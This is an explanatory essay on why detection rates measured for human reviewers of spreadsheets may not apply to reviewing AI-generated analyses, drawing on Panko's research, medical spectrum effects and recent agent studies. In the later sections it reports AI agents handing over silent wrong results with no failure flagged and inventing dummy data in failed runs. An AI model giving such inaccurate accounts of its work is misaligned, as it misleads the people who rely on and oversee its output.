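# Why human-review baselines may not transfer to checking AI-generated analyses

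## Where do the usual figures for human review come from?

Human review means a person checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Accountants check each other's spreadsheets, programmers read each other's code, and statisticians go over analyses before publication. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how well this works, mostly by giving people a document with known errors and counting how many they find. The usual figure for spreadsheets is that a careful reviewer working alone finds about 60 percent of the errors.

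A manager who knows this figure might use it to plan staffing. Her team used to build sales forecasts in spreadsheets by hand, and one colleague checked each forecast before it went out. Now an AI model (a program that writes formulas, code and commentary on request) produces the forecasts, and the same colleague checks them. The manager assumes that he still finds about 60 percent of the errors. She is using the figure as a human-review baseline, which is a detection rate measured on work made by people and used to predict how well review will work elsewhere. She may be right, but the experiments behind the figure measured something narrower than people's general ability to find errors.

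### Detection rates, base rates and what is left over

Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 formulas and 5 of them are wrong. A reviewer flags 7 formulas, of which 3 are wrong and 4 are correct. His detection rate, the share of errors that he finds, is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. His false alarm rate, the share of correct items that he wrongly flags, is 4 out of 95, or about 4 percent. The error base rate, the share of analyses or of steps in them that are wrong before review, is 5 percent here, counted by formula. The 2 errors he missed are the residual errors, the ones that remain after review.

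The manager cannot judge a checked forecast from the detection rate alone, because she also needs to know how many errors it contained before the check. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent some two decades collecting data on spreadsheet errors. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average of 3.9 percent of cells with errors, across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 1,000 separately written formulas contains about 39 errors, and a reviewer who finds 60 percent of them leaves about 16.

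Even a low error rate per formula makes an error somewhere in a large spreadsheet likely. If each of *n* formulas is wrong with probability *b*, independently of the others, the chance that the spreadsheet contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. With *b* at 2 percent and 100 formulas, the chance is 87 percent, as Panko (2008) also calculated in *Thinking is Bad*. If a reviewer then removes 60 percent of the errors, as the manager expects, *b* falls to 0.8 percent, but the chance of at least one error is still about 55 percent.

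False alarms also do harm, which a detection rate does not measure. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, recounts an experiment in which students using a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those without one, because they often accepted wrong suggestions. Similarly, a reviewer who persuades a colleague to "fix" a correct formula introduces an error.

Excel flags some errors with a message such as #DIV/0!, which appears when it cannot resolve a formula. A silent error gives a plausible result and no error message, as when a total stops one row short of the end of a column. An omission error is something an analysis needed but left out. In Panko's example, a company has ten important cost items but its spreadsheet has rows for only nine, and nothing in the spreadsheet marks the missing one.

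Omissions and silent errors are also a problem for researchers, who cannot calculate a detection rate unless they know how many errors there were. Researchers commonly solve this by planting errors, called seeded errors, in a piece of work so that they know what there is to find. Errors that arose while someone was making the work are called natural errors.

### Sixty students and eight errors

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, borrowed its method from software engineering. In code inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, several programmers read a section of a program line by line, looking for faults. Panko adapted a spreadsheet task from earlier experiments by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, seeded the spreadsheet with eight errors and gave it to sixty undergraduates in management information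 systems. Each student inspected it alone, then again in a group of three.

Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors on average, or about five of the eight. The groups reported 83 percent.

That gain came from pooling the errors that the three members had each already found. The groups found no new errors when they met, and one group left out an error that a member had caught beforehand. Panko himself questioned whether the meeting was necessary. Pooling helped most with the kinds of error that individuals had the most trouble finding.

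If three people each had a 63 percent chance of catching any given error, and their misses were independent, at least one of them would catch it 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.37³). The groups of three caught 83 percent. Most of that gap probably reflects errors that were hard for everybody, so all three students missed the same ones. A manager who adds a second and a third reviewer should therefore expect a smaller gain than this calculation predicts. The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone, so she should not rely on reviewers to report how well they did.

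### The pooled figures

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites a larger set of eight laboratory experiments, in which a total of 982 participants also found 63 percent of all seeded errors. By 2016, Panko had counted nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, who found an average of 60 percent, which is the manager's figure.

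The share of errors found varies considerably around the average. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), who independently reviewed much of the same literature in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, report about 55 percent and about 50 percent for two experiments by Galletta's group and 67 percent for one by Howe and Simkin. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, individuals found a third of the errors and groups found two thirds. Expertise explains little of this variation. In Galletta's first experiment, certified public accountants found slightly more errors than other participants, while experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than beginners but found almost exactly the same share.

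Aurigemma and Panko describe detection rates in experiments on program code inspection as similar to the spreadsheet figure, but Panko's own summaries of those rates disagree. A single inspector finds 40 to 60 percent of errors according to *Thinking is Bad*, usually 40 percent or fewer according to the 2007 paper, and 20 to 40 percent according to the 2016 paper. The lower figures deserve more weight because the 2007 and 2016 papers both list the individual experiments behind them. In one of those experiments, by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23 percent of seeded errors and teams of three found 44 percent. The best team found 63 percent, the same share that Panko's students found working alone.

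So calling the detection rates "similar" is generous, because single inspectors seem to find a noticeably smaller share of errors in code than in spreadsheets, even though people wrote both. The programs may have been longer or more difficult than the spreadsheets, and Panko also expected lower detection rates in more complex spreadsheets. Either way, the 60 percent figure comes from a particular kind of spreadsheet task, and it was already an unreliable guide to other human work before anyone applied it to an AI model's work.

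### What the experiments have in common

The spreadsheet experiments share a set-up that offices rarely reproduce. A human author wrote the spreadsheet and human researchers chose its errors, so participants were looking for the kinds of things people think of as mistakes.

In most cases the researchers also planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Panko, in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, advises researchers to use errors from real development exercises instead. When Aurigemma and Panko had people inspect a simple but realistic spreadsheet containing natural errors, the results were consistent with the earlier research. However, they tested only one small spreadsheet, and its errors were made by humans.

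The documents were short and had several errors each. Panko used eight errors. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues also used eight in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), which tested whether layout and visible formulas affected how well 113 MBA students found them. Someone who has just found a third error in a small spreadsheet has good reason to look for a fourth. Working spreadsheets can be much larger. One census of two organisations, which Panko cites, found an average of over 4,000 formulas per file. Powell and colleagues warn against using laboratory error rates to draw conclusions about such files, because laboratory spreadsheets are typically small, built by one person over a short period, and rarely used again.

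Participants also knew that their job was to look for errors. In offices, people often check work by glancing over the results and asking whether they seem reasonable. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) calls this a "whiskey cure", after the popular but ineffective cold remedy. If the manager's colleague mostly checks this way, 60 percent was never his detection rate, whether a person or an AI makes the forecasts. However, Powell and colleagues point out that most of these studies didn't train participants to find errors, so a trained reviewer might do better than the experiments imply.

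Finally, the participants had protected time. Panko required his sixty students to work for the full 45 minutes. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, later disclosed a comparison that he had left out of the original article. Another group of students could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They took 32 minutes on average and found 52 percent of the errors, against 63 percent for the students who had to stay. This side result should not carry too much weight, but it suggests that letting people decide when they are finished can lower the share of errors they find by around ten percentage points.

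### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Detection also depends heavily on the type of error. The most widely used classification of human error comes from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason, and Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, explains how it applies to spreadsheets. If a person's plan is wrong, the error is a mistake, however well they carry it out. For example, an analyst who wrongly believes that revenue should include sales tax, and builds a flawless formula to add it, has made a mistake. If the plan is right but the execution fails, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is a physical or visual error, such as typing 1,050 for 1,500 or clicking on the cell above the right one. A lapse happens in the person's head, usually because memory fails under mental load.

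This scheme describes causes, which a reviewer normally cannot see. Panko and his co-author Richard Halverson therefore sorted spreadsheet errors in a way that stays closer to the finished file. They first separated quantitative errors, which make a final value wrong, from qualitative errors, which do no harm yet but invite trouble later (a tax rate typed into a formula, say, which someone will forget to update). They then divided the quantitative errors into three kinds:

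- mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to a wrong cell;
- logic errors, where the formula uses the wrong method or expresses the right method incorrectly;
- omission errors, where something that belongs in the model is missing.

The two schemes overlap only partly, because an omission can come from a mistake about what the model should cover or from a lapse while building it. In one of Panko's experiments, participants estimated the cost of building two walls, and the task statement mentioned crews of two working three eight-hour days. Many participants left out the crew size, the number of days or the number of hours. Omissions made up 53 percent of all errors on that task, logic errors 44 percent and mechanical errors 3 percent. On a different task, the split was 31, 45 and 23 percent. These proportions, called the error mix, changed substantially between the two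 tasks.

The categories are less tidy outside the laboratory. Powell and colleagues object that someone who finds a faulty financial formula in a working file cannot tell whether its author mistyped an input, misunderstood the function or did not know the finance. They also note that researchers have never settled on one classification. Still, the kinds of error differ so much in how often people find them that some classification is needed. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko offers these estimates, in which he relabels logic errors as formula errors and counts omissions among errors in the overall model:

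| Kind of error | Example | Approximate detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Typing or pointing error | 85 to 99 percent |
| Formula error | Wrong method, or right method wrongly expressed | 40 to 60 percent |
| Modelling error | Wrong requirements, missing item | About 0 percent |

Panko calls the numbers rough. They also combine studies of people building spreadsheets, who correct many of their own typing errors, with studies of people inspecting them, so the figure in the top row is probably too high for someone reviewing a finished spreadsheet. According to Panko's 2000 paper, inspectors' detection rates approach 90 percent only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. Rates were lower in an experiment by Anderson, in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. None of them found all 14, and fewer than 60 percent caught even the simplest ones. Half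 of the errors had detection rates below 40 percent, and three had rates below 10 percent.

The "about 0" in the bottom row is better supported than it might seem. When the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood watched students solve statistics problems, they noticed 83 percent of their own execution errors and none of the steps they had skipped. Panko's 1999 students, checking someone else's spreadsheet, also found omissions much less often than other kinds of errors. Panko advises reviewers to examine the requirements and the design along with the spreadsheet, since a person who looks only at the spreadsheet is likely to miss many or even most of the errors.

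## What must hold for a detection rate to carry over to new work?

Reviewers find typing errors far more often than missing rows, so an overall detection rate depends on which errors the work happened to contain. It is a weighted average: each kind of error has its own detection rate, and that rate counts in proportion to how common the kind is. For *n* kinds of error,

*D* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

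Here *D* is the overall detection rate, *s* is the share of all errors that belong to one kind, and *d* is the rate at which reviewers find errors of that kind. The shares add up to 1 and are together called the error mix.

The manager's 60 percent is one value of *D*. It will hold for AI-made forecasts if the shares and the rates both stay as they were in the experiments, or if changes in the two happen to cancel out.

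### When only the mix changes

Suppose the colleague who checks the forecasts finds 80 percent of calculation slips, 50 percent of wrong methods and 25 percent of omissions, and that the old and new forecasts contain these errors in different proportions.

| Kind of error | Detection rate | Share of errors, old forecasts | Share of errors, new forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 80 percent | 60 percent | 10 percent |
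| Wrong method | 50 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Omission | 25 percent | 15 percent | 40 percent |

For the old forecasts, the overall detection rate is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 64 percent. For the new ones, it is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 43 percent. The colleague finds each kind of error at the same rate as before, but he now misses 57 of every 100 errors instead of 36, and 30 of those 57 are omissions.

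The manager could have predicted the 43 percent without a new experiment by weighting the old detection rate for each kind of error by that kind's estimated share of the new errors. Without an estimate of those shares, she would know only that the overall rate must lie between 25 and 80 percent, which is too wide a range for planning staffing.

The mix of errors also shifts when people correct their own work before handing it over. In Allwood's study of students solving statistics problems, as reported by Panko, the students made 327 errors, about six in ten of them execution errors such as miscalculations. They caught most of these, so execution errors made up only 29 percent of the errors left. Skipped steps, which nobody caught, rose from 9 percent of the errors made to more than a quarter of those left. If the students had checked again and found each kind at the same rate as before,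 they would have found between 34 and 43 percent of the remaining errors, compared with more than half the first time. Those rates describe people checking their own work, so they are weak evidence of how well a colleague would do, but a colleague who reviews a finished spreadsheet also starts with the errors left after self-correction.

### When the reviewer changes

Now suppose the new forecasts look so tidy that the colleague starts to skim them. His detection rates fall to 60 percent for slips, 40 percent for wrong methods and 15 percent for omissions, which gives an overall rate of 32 percent with the new mix. Reweighting the old rates would still give 43 percent, because those were measured before he began to skim. The manager has to measure his rates again. The rates could also rise, for instance if the colleague distrusts the AI model and reads its formulas more closely than he read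 his coworkers'.

Reweighting also fails if the categories are too broad. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reprints the results of Anderson's experiment error by error. His 65 participants found an average of 37 percent of the 15 planted errors. Two of the errors involved COUNTIF, an Excel function that counts the cells meeting a condition. Participants found one 51 percent of the time and the other 8 percent.

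Participants found an omitted variable more often than any other error, 58 percent of the time, which conflicts with Panko's estimate that reviewers find about 0 percent of omissions. Perhaps this omission was easier to find because the variable was missing from a formula that participants could read, whereas a missing row leaves nothing to inspect. Whatever the reason, a manager who applied a single detection rate to all omissions could badly overestimate or underestimate how many reviewers would find.

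Anderson's results also show how much a reported detection rate depends on which errors the researcher chooses. More than half of the participants found each of the seven easiest errors, and the average detection rate for those seven was 55 percent. For the other eight, it was 20 percent. If Anderson had planted only those seven, he would have reported a rate close to the usual one, with the same participants and spreadsheet.

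Some of this variation comes from how strange an error makes the result look. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had people think aloud as they worked and found that participants most often noticed their own errors because a calculation gave an extreme value. A calculation slip that turns a profit margin of 4 percent into 400 percent is therefore much easier to notice than one that turns it into 5 percent.

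### The same problem in medicine

Doctors run into this problem when they choose a diagnostic test. A test's sensitivity, the medical equivalent of a detection rate, is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly identifies. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, early writers on diagnostic reasoning, took sensitivity to depend on the disease and not on the population. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study could misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it included too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

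Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this variation the spectrum effect. They say it arises because many diseases range from barely present to obvious, and tests mostly go wrong on people near the borderline. In one of their examples, researchers try out a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where almost every woman is either clearly pregnant or very likely not. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

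A test's detection rate can differ greatly between groups of patients. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) covered 366 adults who had a dipstick test for urinary tract infection. The test detected 92 percent of infections among patients who had many typical symptoms and whom clinicians thought likely to be infected. It detected 56 percent among the other patients, although that figure has a very wide margin of error. The laboratory staff who ran the tests did not know what the clinicians suspected, so their expectations cannot explain the gap.

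*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) is a closer parallel to spreadsheet review because the test was a person examining samples by eye. The same experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from patients in Portugal and Mozambique for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and the researchers used a genetic test to determine who was infected. The pathologists found the bacterium in 96 percent of the infected Portuguese patients but only 66 percent of the infected Mozambican patients.

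More than 90 percent of the patients in each group were infected, so a low infection rate in one group does not explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to lighter infections among the Mozambican patients. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 21 percent of the Mozambicans had only mild colonisation, against 5 percent of the Portuguese. The groups differed in other ways too (the Portuguese were shipyard workers, nearly all men), but a pathologist is clearly more likely to miss a few bacteria than many.

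In these two studies, the mix of patients seems to explain most of the difference. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, also examined the readers' behaviour. They analysed cervical smears from 1,781 women, some of whom had come for routine screening and others who had been referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Pathologists read every smear once under normal conditions. Two pathologists then reread the smears without knowing each woman's history or where the smear came from, and settled their disagreements afterwards.

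| Reading | Sensitivity, screening | Sensitivity, referral clinic | False alarm rate, screening | False alarm rate, referral clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 70 percent | 93 percent | 6 percent | 40 percent |
| Without context | 75 percent | 89 percent | 8 percent | 23 percent |

Under normal conditions, sensitivity was 23 percentage points higher in the referral clinic than in the screening group. When the pathologists did not know which women had been referred, the gap shrank to 14 points. They seem to have been readier to call a smear abnormal when they knew the woman had been referred, so they found more disease but also raised more false alarms. The remaining 14 points probably come from differences between the women. This split is rough, because the second reading also had the advantage of two pathologists, and only 70 women in the screening group had the disease.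 Still, it suggests that knowing where a sample came from can change how a reader judges it, and a reviewer who knows that an AI model built a spreadsheet is in a similar position.

### The case for a stable rate

These complications may matter little for error-finding in practice, because people seem to find errors at similar rates in quite different kinds of work. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* describes the rates for spreadsheets, software and proofreading as consistent with each other, and treats this agreement as a reason for confidence in the results. Experience with spreadsheets barely changes the rate at which people find errors in them. If human attention limits how many errors people can find, that would explain the pattern, and there is no obvious reason the limit would change when a machine made the spreadsheet.

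The best evidence for this view is Aurigemma and Panko's study of natural errors, in which students found 56 percent of the errors in spreadsheets that other students had built to project a company's income.

In the same study, Excel's built-in error checker and a program called Spreadsheet Professional were almost useless at flagging the natural errors. In an earlier study by Nixon and O'Hara, two other programs had caught 80 and 84 percent of 17 planted errors. The comparison is imperfect because the programs were different and because Nixon both planted the errors and scored the results. Even so, human reviewers coped with the switch from planted to natural errors and there was little sign that software did, which counts in favour of the human figure.

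But the rates aren't similar enough to support the argument. Lone code inspectors seem to find fewer errors than spreadsheet reviewers, and Anderson's participants found well under half. Rates also vary widely within a single task. According to *Thinking is Bad*, proofreaders catch 85 to 95 percent of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70 percent of those that produce another real word. The rate for grammatical errors is far lower. So if attention does set a limit, the limit differs for each kind of error. The *d* terms in the formula would then stay steady, but the overall rate would still change with the mix of errors.

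Teams with similar overall detection rates can also differ widely in the mix of errors they make and in how often their reviewers find each type. A second hypothetical team's errors might be 20 percent slips, 40 percent wrong methods and 40 percent omissions, with reviewers who find 90 percent of the slips, 70 percent of the wrong methods and 45 percent of the omissions. The overall rate would be 64 percent, the same as for the old forecasts in the first example. If the two teams swapped reviewers, one team's rate would rise to 78 percent and the other's would fall to 46 percent.

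Another regularity in Panko's work is stronger, but it concerns error rates rather than detection rates. In the 2016 paper, Panko describes a "Grand Unification" in the 1980s, when researchers found that people make errors at nearly identical rates in tasks of comparable difficulty, usually between 1 and 5 per 100 actions. Because this finding is about errors people make in their own work, it doesn't predict how often an AI model makes errors, or what kind.

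The studies also had much in common, which may be why their results agree. In the proofreading, software and spreadsheet studies that *Thinking is Bad* compares, people looked at every word, statement or formula. The code inspection method that Panko adapted for spreadsheets limits a session to about 100 statements and about two hours, because inspectors find fewer errors in longer sessions. It also requires inspectors to know the code and its purpose very well before they start. These rules keep the pressures of ordinary office work from lowering detection rates.

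Finally, both the authors and the reviewers were human. In the slow-cooker study, they were students from the same introductory course in different semesters, so the reviewers may have recognised errors they could easily have made themselves. People also make the planted errors, and Aurigemma and Panko cite software research suggesting that they tend to plant errors that are simple to define. Comparing planted with natural errors therefore tested whether the rate carries over from one set of human errors to another. Moving to AI-made work is a bigger step, and none of these studies tested it.

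I think the usual detection rate is a reasonable first guess for a short spreadsheet that a person wrote and a colleague has time to check line by line. For other work, whether the rate carries over depends on what has changed.

### Which differences change the mix, and which change the reviewer?

AI-made analyses may differ from human-made ones in five ways that matter for review. They affect different parts of the formula.

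| Difference | What it mainly changes | Can the manager reweight the old rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error | The shares | Yes, if the old data cover every kind |
| Share of work that is wrong | The reviewer's behaviour | No |
| Volume | The reviewer's behaviour | No |
| Polish of presentation | The reviewer's behaviour, and perhaps the shares | Only in part |
| Reviewers' ideas of how mistakes arise | The reviewer's behaviour | No |

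A change in the kinds of error is the easiest to deal with if researchers have already studied those kinds, because their detection rates can be reweighted to match the new mix. If an AI model makes errors that human authors rarely or never make, the old data contain no detection rate for them to reweight.

The error base rate is not part of the formula, because a detection rate counts only errors that are present. If the share of wrong formulas fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, the reviewer would still find 60 percent of them, provided that he searched in the same way. But he might not. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people decide whether something is present, allows for the possibility that reviewers who expect few errors demand stronger evidence before they call something an error.

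The volume of work affects detection because reviewers have limited time. A reviewer who reads only half of the formulas can't find errors in the other half, except by noticing that a result looks odd. Polish could affect both the errors and the review, since an AI model that rarely mistypes a number leaves fewer slips to find, and its tidy layout may lead the reviewer to read less closely. Reviewers' expectations about mistakes also guide where they look. A colleague who knows that a particular analyst gets tax rates wrong will check the tax rates first, and that habit may be useless for an AI model's work, or may happen to suit it.

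These effects can also interact. Allwood's students sometimes stopped to look for errors because they had a vague sense that something was wrong. A reviewer who spots two typing errors on the first page has a similar reason to slow down, and he loses it if the AI model makes no typing errors. A change in the mix of errors could therefore lower the rate at which he finds wrong methods and omissions, so the manager should check a reweighted figure against real reviews before relying on it.

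## Do AI analyses contain different kinds of errors?

Many AI models now analyze data as agents, running the code they write, looking at the result and trying again if something went wrong. Suppose the agent that builds the manager's forecasts mistypes a column name. The code stops with an error message, the agent corrects the name, and the colleague who reviews the forecast never sees the error. If the agent picks the wrong column instead, the code runs normally and the forecast contains the wrong total.

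Rerunning code therefore removes errors that cause visible failures and leaves silent ones. The overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is, so rerunning could lower it even if the colleague checks as carefully as before.

### What rerunning removes and what it leaves

AI models make many errors that the filter can catch. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors in code that seven models wrote for 1,651 programming problems. Each error either stopped the code from compiling (being translated into a form the computer can run) or crashed it while it ran. An agent that tests its own code would find most of these before anyone else did.

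*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, on 1,054 tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those runs (70 percent) it returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting any failure. It delivered nothing in 84 runs. A reviewer would have received the other 970 results, and 42 percent of them contained one of these silent errors.

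The pattern was starker in a small materials science test. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) had a single agent calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid. Of 30 runs, 17 passed, 12 contained a silent error and only one contained what they call a "loud" error, meaning an explicit failure or an obviously impossible result.

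Whether an error causes a visible failure can depend on its size. Park and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to run a simulation in time steps of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent uses steps of 3 femtoseconds, the simulation finishes but the physics is wrong, whereas steps of 10 make the simulation crash.

*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the filtering argument. An agent ran 219 times on each of three stages of a particle physics analysis and could correct itself up to five times. It failed 175 times, but only 28 failures counted as "semantic" errors, where the code runs but misinterprets the request. In 36 cases the code could not find a file it needed, and in 30 it called a function wrongly.

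However, a run that ends with a missing file usually gives a reviewer nothing to approve. The agent also invented dummy data in 23 failed runs, and in 41 others all the data had a weight of zero. Code can finish running with either fault, so the share of silent errors was probably well above 28 in 175.

Human analysts also fix visible errors, such as a #DIV/0! in a spreadsheet, before they hand over their work. The mistyped numbers, wrong formulas and missing rows in the older experiments gave no error message, so the human-review baseline already comes from people looking mostly for silent errors. Whether it applies to AI-generated analyses depends on which silent errors AI models make.

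### A join that adds 30 percent

Suppose the manager wants sales by city. The agent has a table of three orders, worth 400, 300 and 300, and a separate list of customers and their addresses. It combines them with a join, which matches rows from the two tables by customer name. Baker has two offices, so it appears twice in the customer list.

| Customer | City | Order value |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Leeds | 400 |
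| Baker | York | 300 |
| Baker | Hull | 300 |
| Clark | Leeds | 300 |

The agent adds up the last column and reports sales of 1,300, but the company sold 1,000. The join ran as written, so no error message appears. The colleague could check every number against the order table, confirm the sum, and find nothing wrong. To catch the error, he would have to notice that three orders had become four rows, or compare the total with the accounts.

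A person building the same table in Excel would probably have used a lookup formula, which usually returns one match per order. She might have put Baker's order in the wrong city, but she wouldn't have counted it twice. The mix of errors therefore also depends on the analyst's tools.

Yan and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. An agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but its code didn't specify how to pair the rows, so it matched every row in one list with every row in the other and produced a neat table of 25 rows. In another case, a join kept only the rows with a match in both tables, and a whole year of data disappeared.

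They also built a system that checks an agent's operations as it works and rejects, for example, a join with no pairing rule. With this system, the share of delivered results whose main error was a wrong data transformation, such as a bad join, fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent, so their share of all silent errors rose from 42 to 56 percent. The upgrade made the agent more reliable but also changed its mix of errors, so a detection rate measured before such an upgrade may not hold afterwards.

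### Where in the analysis do models go wrong?

In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on SDABench, a set of 6,000 questions on synthetic scientific data and 527 on real scientific data. The questions range from simple descriptions to predictions and causal claims. The researchers inspected wrong answers and sorted the errors into five stages of an analysis. The examples here apply those stages to a sales forecast.

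| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model misreads the question | It forecasts the year when the manager asked for the quarter |
| Variable | It uses the wrong data | It counts orders placed instead of orders paid |
| Function | It picks or applies the wrong method | It fits a straight line to seasonal sales |
| Relationship | It misjudges how variables are connected | It credits a December price cut with the Christmas rise |
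| Conclusion | Its final claim doesn't follow from the analysis | It calls a normal fluctuation a trend |

Stronger models made fewer errors of scope and variable choice, but errors of method and relationship persisted. The two smaller Llama models often chose the wrong variable more than 30 percent of the time. Function errors were the most common kind for GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer function errors but more relationship errors. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall on open-ended questions, at 58 percent. It got 95 percent of descriptive questions right but only 35 percent of predictive ones.

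The models gave each answer as a single structured response, apparently without running and revising code, so the filter probably doesn't explain this pattern. Part of the pattern may come from the counting method, because Shi and colleagues recorded only the first error in each answer. If a model chose the wrong variable and then the wrong method, only the variable error counted. A stronger model that chose the right variable more often would have had a larger share of its method errors counted.

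The 15 models include two fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model but none of the strongest models available in October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. If the trend has continued, these newer models make even fewer errors of scope and variable choice, but they may also have improved at choosing methods.

The results from DS-STAR don't fit this trend neatly, because its most common silent errors involved the wrong scope or selection of data. One likely reason is that many of its tasks required finding the right data among many files, whereas each SDABench question comes with its dataset. An agent with access to a company's whole shared drive therefore has more ways to pick the wrong data than one given a single clean table. The manager would need to know which kind of agent hers resembles before relying on either set of results.

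### One task, 164 human teams and 158 AI runs

The most direct comparison between human and AI analysts comes from finance. In an earlier project, 164 research teams independently analysed the same 720 million trades in a European stock index future and estimated how six measures changed over time. For *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave an AI agent the same instructions and collected 158 sets of results. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write code and revised it until it worked if it failed or left results missing.

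The spread of AI results differed significantly from the spread of human results for five of the six measures. The AI and human medians were generally closest on the simpler measures. For clients' share of trading volume, the median AI estimate was a fall of 3.7 percent a year and the median human estimate was a fall of 3.3 percent. The middle half of the AI estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human teams. On more complex measures, such as market efficiency, the AI results were also usually closer together than the human results, but their median was further from the human one.

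Huang and colleagues traced these gaps to choices made along the way. The table shows some of the choices for market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a linear trend to the measure itself | 36 percent | 100 percent |
| Average the relative changes between periods | 58 percent | 0 percent |
| Analyse the data day by day | 32 percent | 1 percent |
| Remove or cap extreme values | 34 percent | 0 percent |
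| Leave out the market's opening or closing period | 24 percent | 0 percent |

To find out which choices mattered most, the researchers recalculated the results along a standard set of analysis paths. For each option, they took the difference in median between estimates that used it and those that didn't, and multiplied it by the gap between how often AI runs and human teams chose it. For market efficiency, the choice of statistical model mattered most. Estimates that used a linear trend had a median about 2.2 percentage points higher than the rest, and every AI run used a linear trend. These differences are associations, since analysts who make one choice also tend to make certain others.

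The paper's title puts "errors" in quotation marks because the researchers use the word for any departure from the human results, without taking a position on whether the AI runs were right or wrong. In one case the agent probably did better than the humans. Averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year biases the estimate downwards, and none of the AI runs averaged relative changes. Menkveld, in a short post also called *AI “Errors”*, calls this a benevolent kind of AI error and says that treating humans as the gold standard "can be debated".

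The model's choices may also reflect its lack of access to the data, which were confidential. It received only a description and wrote its code without seeing a single trade. An analyst who has never seen the extreme values has less reason to remove them, so an agent with full access might have cleaned the data more often. The researchers also tried three other models, which made similar choices, but all of them came from OpenAI.

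Choices like these are hard for a reviewer to catch because they don't show up as wrong formulas. If the colleague checks whether the agent fitted its trend correctly, he will find that it did, but that won't tell him whether it should have fitted a trend at all. Even a defensible choice can mislead if an agent tries several and reports only one. Running the agent again and getting the same answer shouldn't reassure him much either. On some measures, the AI runs agreed closely simply because they had all made the same choices.

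Reviewers can still catch some silent errors in AI analyses by asking whether the results make sense. A tenth of the AI runs estimated that the share of client trades using a particular type of order grew by 120 percent a year or more, which can't continue for long because a share can't exceed 100 percent. Human teams did no better at screening out implausible results, and one estimated that another measure changed by about minus 6.3 million percent a year.

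### Defects in human and AI code

Much larger comparisons exist for ordinary software. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took about 507,000 human-written Python and Java functions and had three AI models write their own versions from the descriptions. They then ran static checkers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

The checkers flagged different problems in human and AI code. In Python, nearly half of the warnings about human code were for accessing parts of a program that were meant to stay internal. AI code often listed inputs it never used. In Java, people tended to write overly complicated logic, while AI code often contained leftover debugging statements or unused parts.

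*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, added C and compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions. The AI functions were roughly half as long and more repetitive, and the kinds of defects still differed. The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and found defects in its code for about two thirds of them. This is weak evidence about typical work, because the tasks came from a set chosen for being especially prone to problems.

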